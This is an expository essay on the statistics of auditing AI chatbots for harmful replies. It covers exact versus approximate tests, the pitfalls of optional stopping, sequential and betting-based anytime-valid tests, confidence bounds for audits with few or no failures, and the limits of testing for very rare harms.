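The auditor's 5% limit on false alarms has to hold in small audits as well as large ones, and in audits that end sooner or later than planned. Even if the auditor fixes n in advance, a formula that suits only large samples can push the false-alarm rate above 5% in a small audit. Deciding when to stop after seeing some of the results can also push the rate above 5%, even with the right formula.

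### Small samples and the bell curve

Many standard tests rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent measurements roughly follows a bell curve. To test the chatbot this way, the auditor first calculates the standard error, which measures how widely the observed rate would scatter for a model exactly at the acceptable limit. It is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 0.32 percentage points for 100 replies. The auditor then reports a breach if the observed rate is more than 1.645 standard errors above the limit, or above 0.62% here.

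One harmful reply in 100 is a rate of 1%, so it triggers a report. But a model at the acceptable limit gives at least one harmful reply in 9.5% of audits of this size, so the false-positive rate is nearly double the intended 5%. The exact binomial test requires two harmful replies for a report, and its false-positive rate is 0.5%.

A somewhat larger sample makes the problem worse:

| Replies (n) | Bell-curve cut-off | False positives | Exact cut-off | False positives |
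|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 9.5% | 2 | 0.5% |
| 223 | 1 | 20.0% | 2 | 2.1% |
| 600 | 2 | 12.2% | 3 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 8.0% | 4 | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 16 | 4.9% | 16 | 4.9% |

The bell curve is smooth and symmetric, but a count with an expected value of 0.1 or 1 moves in whole steps and is skewed because it can't fall below zero. How accurate the approximation is therefore depends much more on the expected number of harmful replies, np, than on n. Even in a sample of a thousand replies, the auditor expects only one harmful reply at the acceptable limit.

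The exact test keeps the false-positive rate within its limit at any planned sample size, even a very small one. With 50 replies, one harmful reply is enough to report a breach, because a model exactly at the allowed rate of harmful replies would give one or more in only 4.9% of such audits.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) give a similar warning about tests of language models in general in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (the CLT is the central limit theorem). They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, simulated 200 sets of answers for each accuracy at each of four sample sizes, and counted how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the intervals based on the bell curve contained it 92.5% of the time. They also point out that the usual formula estimates the scatter from the data, so the interval has zero width if a model gets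 every question right or every question wrong.

Safety audits usually produce this zero-width interval. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, all of 100 replies are harmless 90% of the time, so the formula gives an interval from 0 to 0. The nominal 95% interval contains the true rate in only 9.5% of audits. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, it contains the true rate in 63% of audits. An auditor who presumes non-compliance and passes any model whose interval lies below 1 in 100 would pass a model with that unacceptable rate 37% of the time after 100 replies.

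Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which calculates the scatter from each candidate rate instead of from the data, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. They prefer both to the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval, which is wider than it needs to be. This is good advice for accuracies spread between 0 and 1, but it doesn't apply to the chatbot. After one harmful reply in 100, both recommended intervals exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000, so an auditor who used either would again raise false alarms 9.5% of the time. The exact interval still includes 1 in 1,000. An auditor who has promised a limit on the false-positive rate, rather than good performance on average, has to accept the wider interval.

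### Stopping at the first significant result

Audits often end at a different sample size from the one planned. This is harmless if the reason has nothing to do with the results. For example, if the budget runs out after 640 replies, the auditor can use the exact cut-off for 640.

The false-positive rate can rise when the replies influence the decision to stop testing. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that people who test AI systems often use as few as 10 to 50 cases and decide along the way how many to label.

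Suppose the chatbot's auditor repeats the exact test after every reply and reports a breach at the first significant result. One harmful reply is enough during the first 51 replies, two are enough up to reply 355, three up to reply 818, and four from there to reply 1,000. Each cut-off keeps the 5% limit when the auditor uses it alone. But a compliant model has to stay below all of them, and if its harm rate is 1 in 1,000, the auditor reports a breach in 11.3% of audits.

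In 1969, the medical statisticians Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated how much the false-positive rate rises when researchers repeat a 5% test at equally spaced points as the data come in. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* gives their results: 14.2% after five tests, 37.4% after 100 and 53.0% after 1,000. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives 8% after two tests and 19% after ten. The rate would rise much faster if each test used fresh data, because successive tests share most of their data and tend to agree. A hundred independent tests would produce at least one false positive 99.4% of the time.

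An auditor who keeps repeating a test as new data arrives, and never stops, is certain to get a false alarm eventually. Suppose the auditor tests at the 5% level after 1,000 replies and again after 100,000. The first 1,000 replies are only 1% of the larger sample, so the second result depends almost entirely on new data and has nearly a fresh 5% chance of being a false alarm. The same happens at 10 million replies, and continuing forever gives the auditor an unlimited number of nearly independent chances of a false alarm. Kutta and colleagues make the same point about privacy audits. In their 1,000 simulations of a t-test repeated after each measurement, the false-positive rate had reached about 24% by the 200th measurement.

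Statisticians have complained about this practice since at least the 1940s, and Francis Anscombe called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) recount this history in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* and note that disapproval has had little effect. In an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant. One researcher, who later disowned a famous finding about confident body postures, recalled that her team had tested about 25 people, then 10, then 7, then 5, checking the effect along the way, and that this had seemed like a way to save money.

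An auditor who pays for every label has a good reason to check the results early, because doing so can save money. The auditor would therefore benefit from a test that allows checks at any time and still keeps the false-positive rate within its limit.

### Wald's sequential test

The mathematician Abraham Wald developed the first widely used test of this kind during the Second World War. The US government considered it useful enough to keep secret, so he could not publish it until 1945, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*.

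Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two named rates. After each reply, the auditor updates the likelihood ratio of the unacceptable rate to the acceptable one. A harmful reply is 0.01/0.001 = 10 times as probable from the unacceptable model. A harmless one is 0.99/0.999 ≈ 0.991 times as probable. After n replies, k of them harmful, the ratio is

L = 10ᵏ × 0.991ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Before starting, the auditor sets an upper and a lower boundary for L, based on the false-positive and false-negative rates allowed for the audit. If L reaches the upper boundary, the auditor reports a breach. If L falls to the lower one, the auditor passes the model. While L is between the two, the auditor draws another reply.

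Boundaries of 20 and 1/20 keep both error rates at or below 5%. An audit with these boundaries takes about 250 replies on average for the unacceptable chatbot and about 420 for the acceptable one. The smallest fixed-size audit that keeps both error rates under 5% takes 628. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with equal or lower error rates can need fewer replies on average for either chatbot. Their theorem doesn't cover models with harm rates between those of the two chatbots, and individual audits can run well past 628 replies.

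Wald's test lets the auditor check the result after every reply, but the auditor still has to follow its stopping rule. If the money runs out while L is between the boundaries, the test is inconclusive. An auditor who has stopped and passed the model can't add more replies next month and still claim the original error rates. Later statisticians kept Wald's ratio but removed the requirement to stop.

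### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

Ramdas and colleagues explain the likelihood ratio as the wealth of someone who bets against the null hypothesis. Here, the null hypothesis is that the chatbot gives harmful replies at exactly the acceptable limit of 1 in 1,000. A bookmaker who believes this and offers fair odds pays out 1,000 units for each unit staked on "the next reply is harmful" if it is, and nothing if it isn't.

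The auditor starts with one unit of money. Before each reply, the auditor stakes about 0.9% of the current wealth on "harmful" and keeps the rest. If the reply is harmless, the auditor loses the stake, so the wealth is multiplied by 0.991. If the reply is harmful, the bet returns 1,000 times the stake, which is about nine times the earlier wealth. Adding the money kept back multiplies the wealth by 10 in total. Wald's ratio has the same two factors, so the auditor's wealth always equals L.

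If the bookmaker is right about the model, the auditor gains nothing on average, because the expected factor for one reply is

0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × 0.991 = 1.

For a better model, the expected return on each unit bet is below 1 because the auditor wins less often. So against any compliant model, the auditor's expected wealth never rises above the starting unit, no matter when the auditor stops. Statisticians call a running measure of evidence with this property an e-process. If the auditor's wealth grows large, that is evidence that the bookmaker's odds, and therefore the null hypothesis, are wrong.

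An auditor who staked everything on "harmful" would win a lot if the next reply were harmful, but would lose everything at the first harmless reply and could never recover, however many harmful replies came later. Because gains and losses multiply, the right goal is to maximize the average growth in the logarithm of wealth. The 0.9% stake does this if the true harm rate is 1 in 100. At that rate, the auditor's wealth typically doubles about every 49 replies.

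Zhou and colleagues start from the same likelihood ratio, but use rates of correct answers instead of harm rates, to test whether an AI system's answers fall below a required standard. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a more complex bet to detect changes in a model's behaviour.

### Ville's inequality

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/alpha is at most alpha. To keep the false-positive rate at or below 5%, the auditor therefore reports a breach only when the wealth reaches 20.

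Suppose the auditor plans to stop betting when the wealth reaches 20 or after N replies, whichever comes first. Let q be the probability that the wealth reaches 20 within N replies. Since the wealth can't be negative, its expected value at the end is at least 20q. No stopping rule can make fair or unfavourable bets profitable on average, so this expected value is at most the starting wealth of 1. Therefore 20q ≤ 1, and q is at most 5%. This is true for every N, so the 5% limit also holds for an audit that never ends.

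The auditor can therefore check the result after every reply and stop for any reason, or resume after a break with the same wealth. A test with this guarantee is called anytime-valid.

One harmful reply from the chatbot is never enough, because it takes the wealth to at most 10, and the wealth must reach 20. Two are enough if the auditor has seen at most 177 harmless replies by then, since 100 × 0.991¹⁷⁷ is just above 20 (using the unrounded factor). Three are enough with at most 432 harmless replies, and four with at most 686.

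The real false-positive rate of this audit is about 2.4%, even if it runs forever. This is less than half the permitted 5% because the wealth usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it. One harmful reply may raise the wealth from 7 to 70, but the proof uses only the fact that it reached at least 20. Ramdas and colleagues describe this overshoot as usually a minor effect, but it is larger here because each harmful reply multiplies the wealth by ten.

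Overshoot also affects how long the audit takes. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

0.01 × ln 10 + 0.99 × ln 0.991 ≈ 0.0141

per reply. Wald's approximation divides the distance to the boundary, ln 20 ≈ 3.0, by this growth and gives about 213 replies. It assumes that the wealth lands exactly on 20. Allowing for the overshoot raises the average to about 275.

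### What the freedom to stop costs

The betting test misses more bad models than a fixed-size test with the same maximum number of replies. With at most 300 replies, the betting test misses a model with a rate of 1 in 100 in 34% of audits, while the exact binomial test misses it in 20%. With at most 1,000 replies, the figures are 2.6% and 1.0%. An auditor who knows that there will be exactly 300 replies, and can prove that this number was planned in advance, should use the exact test.

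The auditor also has to choose the bet before seeing the reply. An auditor who picks the most profitable bet after seeing the replies can make almost any model fail the audit, and Ville's inequality no longer applies.

A bet chosen in advance may turn out to be poor. The chatbot's auditor bets as if the harm rate were 1 in 100. If the true rate is 1 in 300, the model is over the acceptable limit, but harmful replies are too rare to make up for the lost stakes, and the auditor's wealth tends to shrink. The break-even rate is about 0.39%. Below it, collecting more replies tends to weaken the evidence, which never happens with the fixed-size test.

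The auditor can fix this by dividing the starting money between several bets. Suppose half goes on the bet designed for 1 in 100 and half on one designed for 1 in 300. The total is still an e-process, because an average of fair bets is fair. In the worst case, one half loses everything and the other has to grow 40-fold, instead of 20-fold, for the total to reach 20. For a model with a rate of 1 in 100, the split adds about 50 replies. For a model with a rate of 1 in 300, the auditor now reaches 20 after roughly 2,200 replies on average, by Wald's approximation.

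Ramdas and colleagues describe another method, in which the auditor estimates the harm rate from the replies so far and bets on that estimate in the next round. This is valid because each bet uses only past replies. However, the auditor has to smooth the estimate. After 50 harmless replies, the observed harm rate is zero. Betting on that rate would mean staking everything on the next reply being harmless, so the first harmful reply would reduce the auditor's wealth to zero.

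### Looks scheduled in advance

Medical trials usually handle early looks at the results differently. Doctors can't ethically wait for the last patient if one treatment is clearly better, but they don't need to check after every patient. In Pocock's survey of 40 cancer trials, researchers analysed the results of 33 while the trials were still running. Of the 38 trials for which researchers answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

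Pocock proposed that researchers decide in advance how many times they will look at the data and use a stricter significance level each time, so that the overall false-positive rate stays at 5%. With five looks, each test has to be significant at 1.58%, and with ten looks at 1.06%. His example is a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth and last look, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and in 23 of 67 on the other. A single test at the end would have given a p-value of about 3.9%, which is below 5% but above 1.58%, and Pocock called the difference "interesting but inconclusive".

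These are group-sequential plans, and researchers can divide the permitted 5% in other ways. The O'Brien–Fleming plan is very strict at first and leaves most of the 5% for the last look. With three looks, it requires p-values below about 0.05%, 1.4% and 4.5% in turn. According to *Sequential Analysis*, a 1983 plan by Lan and DeMets specifies only how fast to use up the 5% as data accumulate, so the researcher doesn't have to fix the number or timing of the looks in advance. But the results still mustn't influence the decision to look, and an auditor who takes an extra look because the last batch seemed bad can exceed the 5% limit.

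Suppose the chatbot's auditor schedules looks at 300, 600 and 1,000 replies. The ordinary exact cut-offs of 2, 3 and 4 would give a false-positive rate of 5.5%. Raising the last cut-off to 5 lowers it to 4.9%, of which 3.7 percentage points come from the first look, 1.1 from the second and 0.1 from the third.

The next table compares this plan with the others for an audit of at most 1,000 replies. Under each plan, the auditor stops as soon as the verdict is settled. The auditor can do this even in the single test, because after a fourth harmful reply, no later reply can change the outcome.

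| Plan | False positives at 1 in 1,000 | False negatives at 1 in 100 | Average replies for a model at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single exact test: 4 harmful replies by 1,000 | 1.9% | 1.0% | about 400 |
| Three looks: 2 by 300, 3 by 600 or 5 by 1,000 | 4.9% | 1.6% | about 230 |
| Betting test: wealth reaches 20 | 2.3% | 2.6% | about 270 |
| Exact test redone after every reply | 11.3% | 0.5% | about 170 |

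The last plan looks the most efficient only because it exceeds the false-positive limit. Its extra false alarms come from changing the cut-off as replies arrive, not from looking early. In the single test, the auditor can also watch every reply without adding false alarms, because the cut-off stays at 4 throughout.

Of the three plans that keep the false-positive rate within 5%, the scheduled one misses fewer problems and uses fewer replies than the betting test. It does so by using almost the whole 5%, which is possible because the auditor knows the schedule and the maximum. If a regulator asks for another 500 replies after the thousandth, the scheduled plan gives the auditor no useful way to test them, since only about 0.1 percentage points of the 5% remain. With the betting test, the auditor can continue from the current wealth.

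### When nobody can verify the stopping rule

Readers can rely on a scheduled plan only as far as the evidence shows that the auditor followed it. Medicine has institutions that help provide such evidence. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* notes that McPherson already wanted trial protocols to fix the number and timing of the looks. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, also says that researchers should set their method for multiple looks in the protocol.

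AI audits often lack such a protocol. Suppose an outside group reports 2 harmful replies in 300 and calls it a breach. If the group planned 300 replies from the start, the exact test supports the claim, with a p-value of 3.7%. If it kept sampling until the count looked bad enough, that p-value means little. The published numbers are the same either way, and even an honest group may be unable to prove which it did.

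The betting test gives a valid p-value whatever the stopping rule, so the reader doesn't need to know which rule the group used. Two harmful and 298 harmless replies give a wealth of 100 × 0.991²⁹⁸, or about 6.7. The p-value is one divided by the wealth, or about 15%, so the finding deserves a follow-up but doesn't prove a breach. The group could collect more replies and continue the calculation, and the developer could check the result with a pocket calculator.

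Developers can exploit a hidden stopping rule as well. Under a presumption of non-compliance, the audit should pass a model that gives harmful replies 1 time in 100 at most 5% of the time. But if the developer watches the results and stops as soon as the exact test permits a pass, such a model passes within 1,000 replies in 11.8% of audits. Reversing the bets prevents this. Each harmless reply then multiplies the wealth by about 1.009, and each harmful one divides it by 10. The chance of passing an unacceptable model stays at or below 5% no matter when the developer stops. A model can pass if its first 332 replies are all harmless.

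The betting test doesn't protect against an auditor who hides data. An auditor who loses money on the first 400 replies, throws them away and starts again with one unit gets another chance of a false alarm, and can repeat this until one occurs. Choosing the bet in secret causes a similar problem, because a reader can't tell whether the auditor chose it before or after seeing the replies. The regulator has prevented this for the chatbot by publishing the two limits, which completely determine the bet. To prevent hidden restarts, the auditor has to keep a complete log of replies, in order, from the first query.

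## What an audit with few or no failures can certify

An auditor who has to certify a model, rather than prove a breach, starts by presuming that the model does not comply. For the chatbot, the null hypothesis is then a harm rate of 1 in 100 or more. The auditor holds the probability of false certification, which means passing a model whose harm rate is at or above that limit, at 5%. Good models produce very few harmful replies in an audit, and often none. An auditor who finds none in 50 replies can certify much less than one who finds none in 5,000.

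### No harmful replies

A single reply from a model with harm rate p is harmless with probability 1 − p, so n independent replies are all harmless with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1 in 100 of a model's replies is harmful, the chance that an audit finds no harmful replies is 5.004% with 298 replies and 4.95% with 299. An auditor who passes a model only when the audit finds none therefore needs at least 299 replies to keep the chance of certifying such a model below 5%.

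The auditor can also start from the clean result and ask which harm rates it rules out. It rules out every rate at which a clean result would have a probability below 5%. The boundary u solves (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the upper confidence bound for a clean result. It is 2.95% after 100 replies, 0.997% after 299 and 0.30% after 1,000.

The bound u is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small u, the logarithm of 1 − u is close to −u. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have operated on more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. With smaller samples the rule is too pessimistic.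 For 20 trials it gives 15%, while the exact bound is 13.9%.

The bound falls below the true harm rate only when the failure count is so low that a model with that rate would produce a count that low less than 5% of the time. The bound is therefore wrong in fewer than 5% of audits. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives this proof to guarantee the error rate of a language model that acts as a judge. The 5% is how often the method goes wrong over many audits, not the probability that this particular chatbot's harm rate is above the bound. That probability also depends on how plausible a high rate was before the audit.

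Readers should check whether a "95%" bound is one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% for each end, so after n replies with no failures, its upper end is about 3.7/n instead of the 3/n given by the rule of three. After 299 harmless replies, that upper end is 1.23%, so the auditor could not pass the chatbot without extending the run to 368 harmless replies.

### A few harmful replies

When the auditor has counted k harmful replies, the same reasoning gives the Clopper–Pearson bound, which two statisticians, C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson, published in 1934. It is the harm rate u at which k or fewer harmful replies would have a probability of exactly 5%:

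Σ C(n, i) · uⁱ · (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, adding up i = 0, 1, …, k.

With k = 0, only the first term remains, so the formula reduces to the one above. In an audit of 299 replies, one harmful reply raises the bound from 0.997% to 1.58%, and two raise it to 2.09%. In an audit of 1,000 replies, four harmful replies give a bound of 0.91% and five give 1.05%.

Passing a model only if this bound is below the unacceptable limit gives the same results as the exact binomial test, so the chatbot's auditor can accept four harmful replies in 1,000 but not five.

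*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI systems, applies the procedure to an evaluator's own false alarms. In a control group of 20 components the evaluator raised none. The upper bound is 13.9%, and because the tolerance fixed in advance was 20%, the verdict was "safety confirmed". The paper adds that this does not mean that the evaluator has no false positives. (With a tolerance as generous as 20%, 14 clean trials would have been enough.)

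Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use Clopper–Pearson intervals on the replies to one fixed prompt instead of a population of prompts. They saw no harmful replies at a low "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's replies are, and four at a higher one. They object that the interval's lower end stays at zero until a harmful reply turns up, and that the interval then jumps. The lower end matters to someone who wants to prove that a harm exists, and the researchers propose another method for it. Only the upper end matters for certification, and it should jump when a harmful reply turns up, because that reply is evidence against the model's safety.

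Developers rarely publish both the number of failures and the number of trials, which this calculation requires. Kaur looked through nine public documents about leading models and found only one result that gave exact figures for both. In Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, four of 328 prompts led to a response that was judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%, so the result could not certify a limit of 1 in 100. This is a rate per prompt. Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, but the card doesn't say how many replies were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per reply.

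### How many failures to allow

An audit that requires no harmful replies in 299 rarely passes an unacceptable chatbot, but a model at the acceptable limit of 1 harmful reply in 1,000 also fails 25.9% of the time. The auditor can allow a harmful reply or two without certifying more bad models if the sample is made large enough. Each plan in the next table uses the smallest sample that keeps the chance of certifying a model that gives 1 harmful reply in 100 below 5%.

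| Harmful replies allowed | Replies (n) | Chance of failing a model at 1 in 1,000 | Harm rate a model needs to pass 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 25.9% | 1 in 5,800 |
| 1 | 473 | 8.2% | 1 in 1,300 |
| 2 | 628 | 2.6% | 1 in 770 |
| 3 | 773 | 0.8% | 1 in 570 |

All four plans protect users equally well against a model whose harm rate is at the unacceptable limit. The larger plans make a good model less likely to fail the audit. For a model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, testing 329 more replies cuts the risk of an undeserved failure from one in four to one in forty, so its developer has good reason to pay for them. The developer of a model with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 gains little from the extra replies, since that model already passes the smallest plan 97% of the time.

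A larger sample makes a good model more likely to pass only if the audit also allows more failures. If a regulator raises the sample to 1,000 replies and still allows no failures, 63% of models whose failure rate is at the acceptable limit will fail the audit.

Industrial inspectors have long used plans like these. They call the risk of rejecting a good product the producer's risk and the risk of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. Of the two risks, only the producer's depends on which plan in the table is used, so a regulator could let the developer choose the plan, provided the developer chooses before the audit starts.

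### Why the allowance has to come first

Switching to a larger plan after a failure raises the false certification rate. Suppose the auditor plans for 299 replies with no failures but sees one harmful reply. The auditor then draws 174 more and switches to the plan that allows one failure in 473. If another harmful reply turns up, the auditor moves on to the plan that allows two in 628. Each plan used alone has a false certification rate just under 5%, but with three chances to pass, an unacceptable model passes 9.3% of the time.

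The same problem occurs if the auditor collects 628 replies and then searches the log for a stretch that meets one of the plans.

An auditor can build a second chance into the plan from the start, but the first stage must then be stricter. For the chatbot, the auditor could draw 368 replies and pass the model if all are harmless. If exactly one is harmful, the auditor draws 129 more and passes the model if all of those are harmless. Otherwise the model fails. An unacceptable model passes at the first stage in 2.48% of audits and at the second in 2.52%, which together are just within the 5% limit. A model that gives a harmful reply 1 time in 1,000 fails in 8.4% of audits, about as often as under the plan that allows one failure in 473, but the two-stage plan needs only about 400 replies on average for such a model.

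If the auditor draws exactly 299 replies as planned and finds one harmful, the model fails, but the auditor can still report an upper confidence bound of 1.58% on the rate of harmful replies. The bound is valid for any count of harmful replies, as long as the counts didn't influence the sample size. A reader with a more lenient limit, say 1 in 50, can use the bound to conclude that the model meets that limit, even though the auditor didn't set out to test it.

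### Rarer harms

An unacceptable limit of 1 in 100 may suit bad medical advice. For instructions that could help someone to build a weapon, a regulator would presumably want a much lower one. Kaur calculated how often a model would produce a clean result at different harm rates:

| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
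| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | below 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

If the unacceptable limit is a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a model at that limit has a 59.4% chance of passing all 520 AdvBench prompts and being falsely certified. If the limit is 1 in 100, a model at that limit has only a 0.5% chance. Whether a pass is an error depends on the limit chosen. In the chatbot example, a rate of 1 in 1,000 is acceptable, so passing a model with that rate would be correct.

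To keep the chance of false certification below 5%, an auditor needs 299 independent trials for a failure-rate limit of 1 in 100, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000. Seven of the eight evaluation suites in Kaur's comparison are large enough for the first limit, and none is large enough for the other two. Kaur concludes that a developer with a clean result on AdvBench should publish the upper bound on the failure rate, about 1 in 174, instead of reporting that the model produced no harmful outputs. That seems right, and the developer loses only a more favorable headline.

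### How far a clean result should move a belief

The 5% standard depends only on how often an unacceptable model would slip through. But a clean result is persuasive only if it is also more likely to come from a safe model. Kaur measures this with the likelihood ratio of a clean result,

Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]ⁿ,

where p_u is the unsafe rate and p_s the safe one. Multiplying the odds that the model is unsafe by Λ₀ gives the odds after the audit. For 299 replies from the chatbot, the ratio is 4.95% divided by 74.1%, or about 1/15. Someone who thought before the audit that the two kinds of model were equally likely should afterwards give odds of 15 to 1 that the chatbot is the acceptable kind.

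Kaur sets the safe rate at half the unsafe rate because safety reports most often claim a 50% improvement. This difference is harder to detect than the chatbot's, where the two limits differ by a factor of ten. With 520 prompts and failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the unsafe model gives a clean result 59% of the time and the safer one 77% of the time. A clean result therefore raises the odds that the model is the safer one by a factor of only 1.3.

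Solving the formula for n gives the number of trials for a required change in the odds. Kaur's figures, rounded up to whole trials, are:

| Clean result changes the odds by | Unsafe rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

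The last row applies if releasing an unsafe model counts as 100 times worse than a needless delay and the odds before testing are even. Under the earlier rule, the developer may then release the model only if the likelihood ratio is 1/100 or less. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 100, this takes 915 clean trials, which is well within current practice. If it is 1 in 10,000, this takes 92,097. These numbers depend heavily on how far apart the safe and unsafe rates are. If the chatbot's safe rate is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 200, 509 clean replies are enough.

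For any testing budget there is a harm rate so low that even a clean result from the whole budget says little. If the auditor can afford at most N independent trials, wants Λ₀ to be no higher than τ, and the safe rate is r times the unsafe one, the boundary is approximately

p_min = −ln τ / (N(1 − r)).

Suppose a safe model fails half as often as an unsafe one. Finding no failures in 100,000 trials then meets even a modest requirement, doubling the odds that the model is safe, only if the unsafe rate is at least about 1.4 in 100,000, or 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that for harms rarer than this, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

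The boundary depends on the audit's budget, and Kaur assumes 100,000 trials. An auditor with ten times the money can lower the boundary tenfold. The harm rate also depends on what the judge counts as harmful. A judge who also flags borderline replies will count more replies as harmful, which can lift a category above the boundary, but the audit then certifies the absence of borderline replies as well as disastrous ones. The formula also assumes plain sampling with independent trials, and there are cheaper ways to estimate rare harms.

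One harmful reply in 520 prompts can be evidence for a higher or a lower failure rate, depending on which rates are being compared. If the two candidates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, it multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by 1.5. If they are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the worse model would give about five harmful replies on average and the better one between two and three, so a count of one multiplies the odds in favour of the better model by nearly seven. An audit rule that fails every model with a single harmful reply ignores this evidence.

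### Claiming that a model lacks a dangerous capability

Similar arithmetic applies when a developer claims that a model *cannot* do something, such as carry out a cyberattack. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, listed for the International Conference on Machine Learning 2026) treats this as a one-sided test of the null hypothesis that the model succeeds at a rate of p₀ or more. The paper derives exact tests, power curves and corrections for evaluating several capabilities at once.

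They applied these tools to published evaluations and report that several widely cited negative findings are underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims imply. Their abstract doesn't name the evaluations, so readers can't judge from it how serious the shortfall is. Running too few attempts could produce such a shortfall. If a model failed all ten attempts at AISI's simulated corporate network, the upper bound on its success rate would still be 26%. To claim a rate below 1 in 100, AISI would need 299 failed attempts at a task that takes a person 20 hours.

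Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that if a model really lacks the capability, a version of Wald's sequential test can cut the average number of these expensive trials by as much as 40% without weakening the guarantees. This is plausible, since for a chatbot that fails once in 1,000 replies, Wald's test needs a third fewer replies on average than the best fixed plan (about 420 instead of 628). However, the reduction depends on which fixed plan is used for comparison. A model that never fails passes Wald's test after 332 replies, but passes the fixed plan that allows no failures after 299.

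Such a test measures the model's success rate with the evaluators' prompts, tools and time limits. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a success establishes a lower bound on what a system can do, and that real applications may get much higher performance out of it than a controlled evaluation. An upper confidence bound applies only to the setup tested. After 299 failed attempts, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the model, run this way, succeeds less than 1% of the time. Kaur argues that a clean result, whatever n is, gives almost no information about whether a cleverer attacker would do better.

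So the statistical claim that a capability is absent "at a rate of 1 in 100" can be sound even when it would be unsound to say that the model lacks the capability. A developer who reports the statistical claim should make sure readers don't take it to mean that the capability is missing altogether.

### The precedent of life-critical software

Engineers faced the same problem decades earlier with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. A system exactly at that limit would average ten billion hours between failures. Testing one copy until its first failure would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still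 take 114 years. By the rule of three, a test without failures would have to run about three times as long to show with 95% confidence that the system meets the limit.

Butler and Finelli then examine two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how a program's failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. In one experiment, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. The trend is also based only on failure rates high enough to measure, and no feasible test would show whether it holds at rates a trillion times lower.

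The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let them vote. If the versions fail independently, multiplying their failure rates gives a tiny probability that they all fail at once. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and far more of them failed on the same inputs than independence would predict. A chatbot developer might multiply failure rates in the same way when a separate filter checks the model's replies. If the model gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 and the filter misses one harmful reply in 1,000, the pair lets through one in a million only if the filter is no worse at catching the kinds of harmful replies this model tends to write. To confirm that rate directly, an auditor would need about three million trials of the model and filter together.

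Littlewood and Strigini came to a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed how much failure-free testing is needed to support a given claim at a given confidence, and left readers to decide whether that much testing was feasible. Engineers have sometimes read this result as a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, below which testing can prove nothing. Littlewood and Strigini reject that reading in their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*

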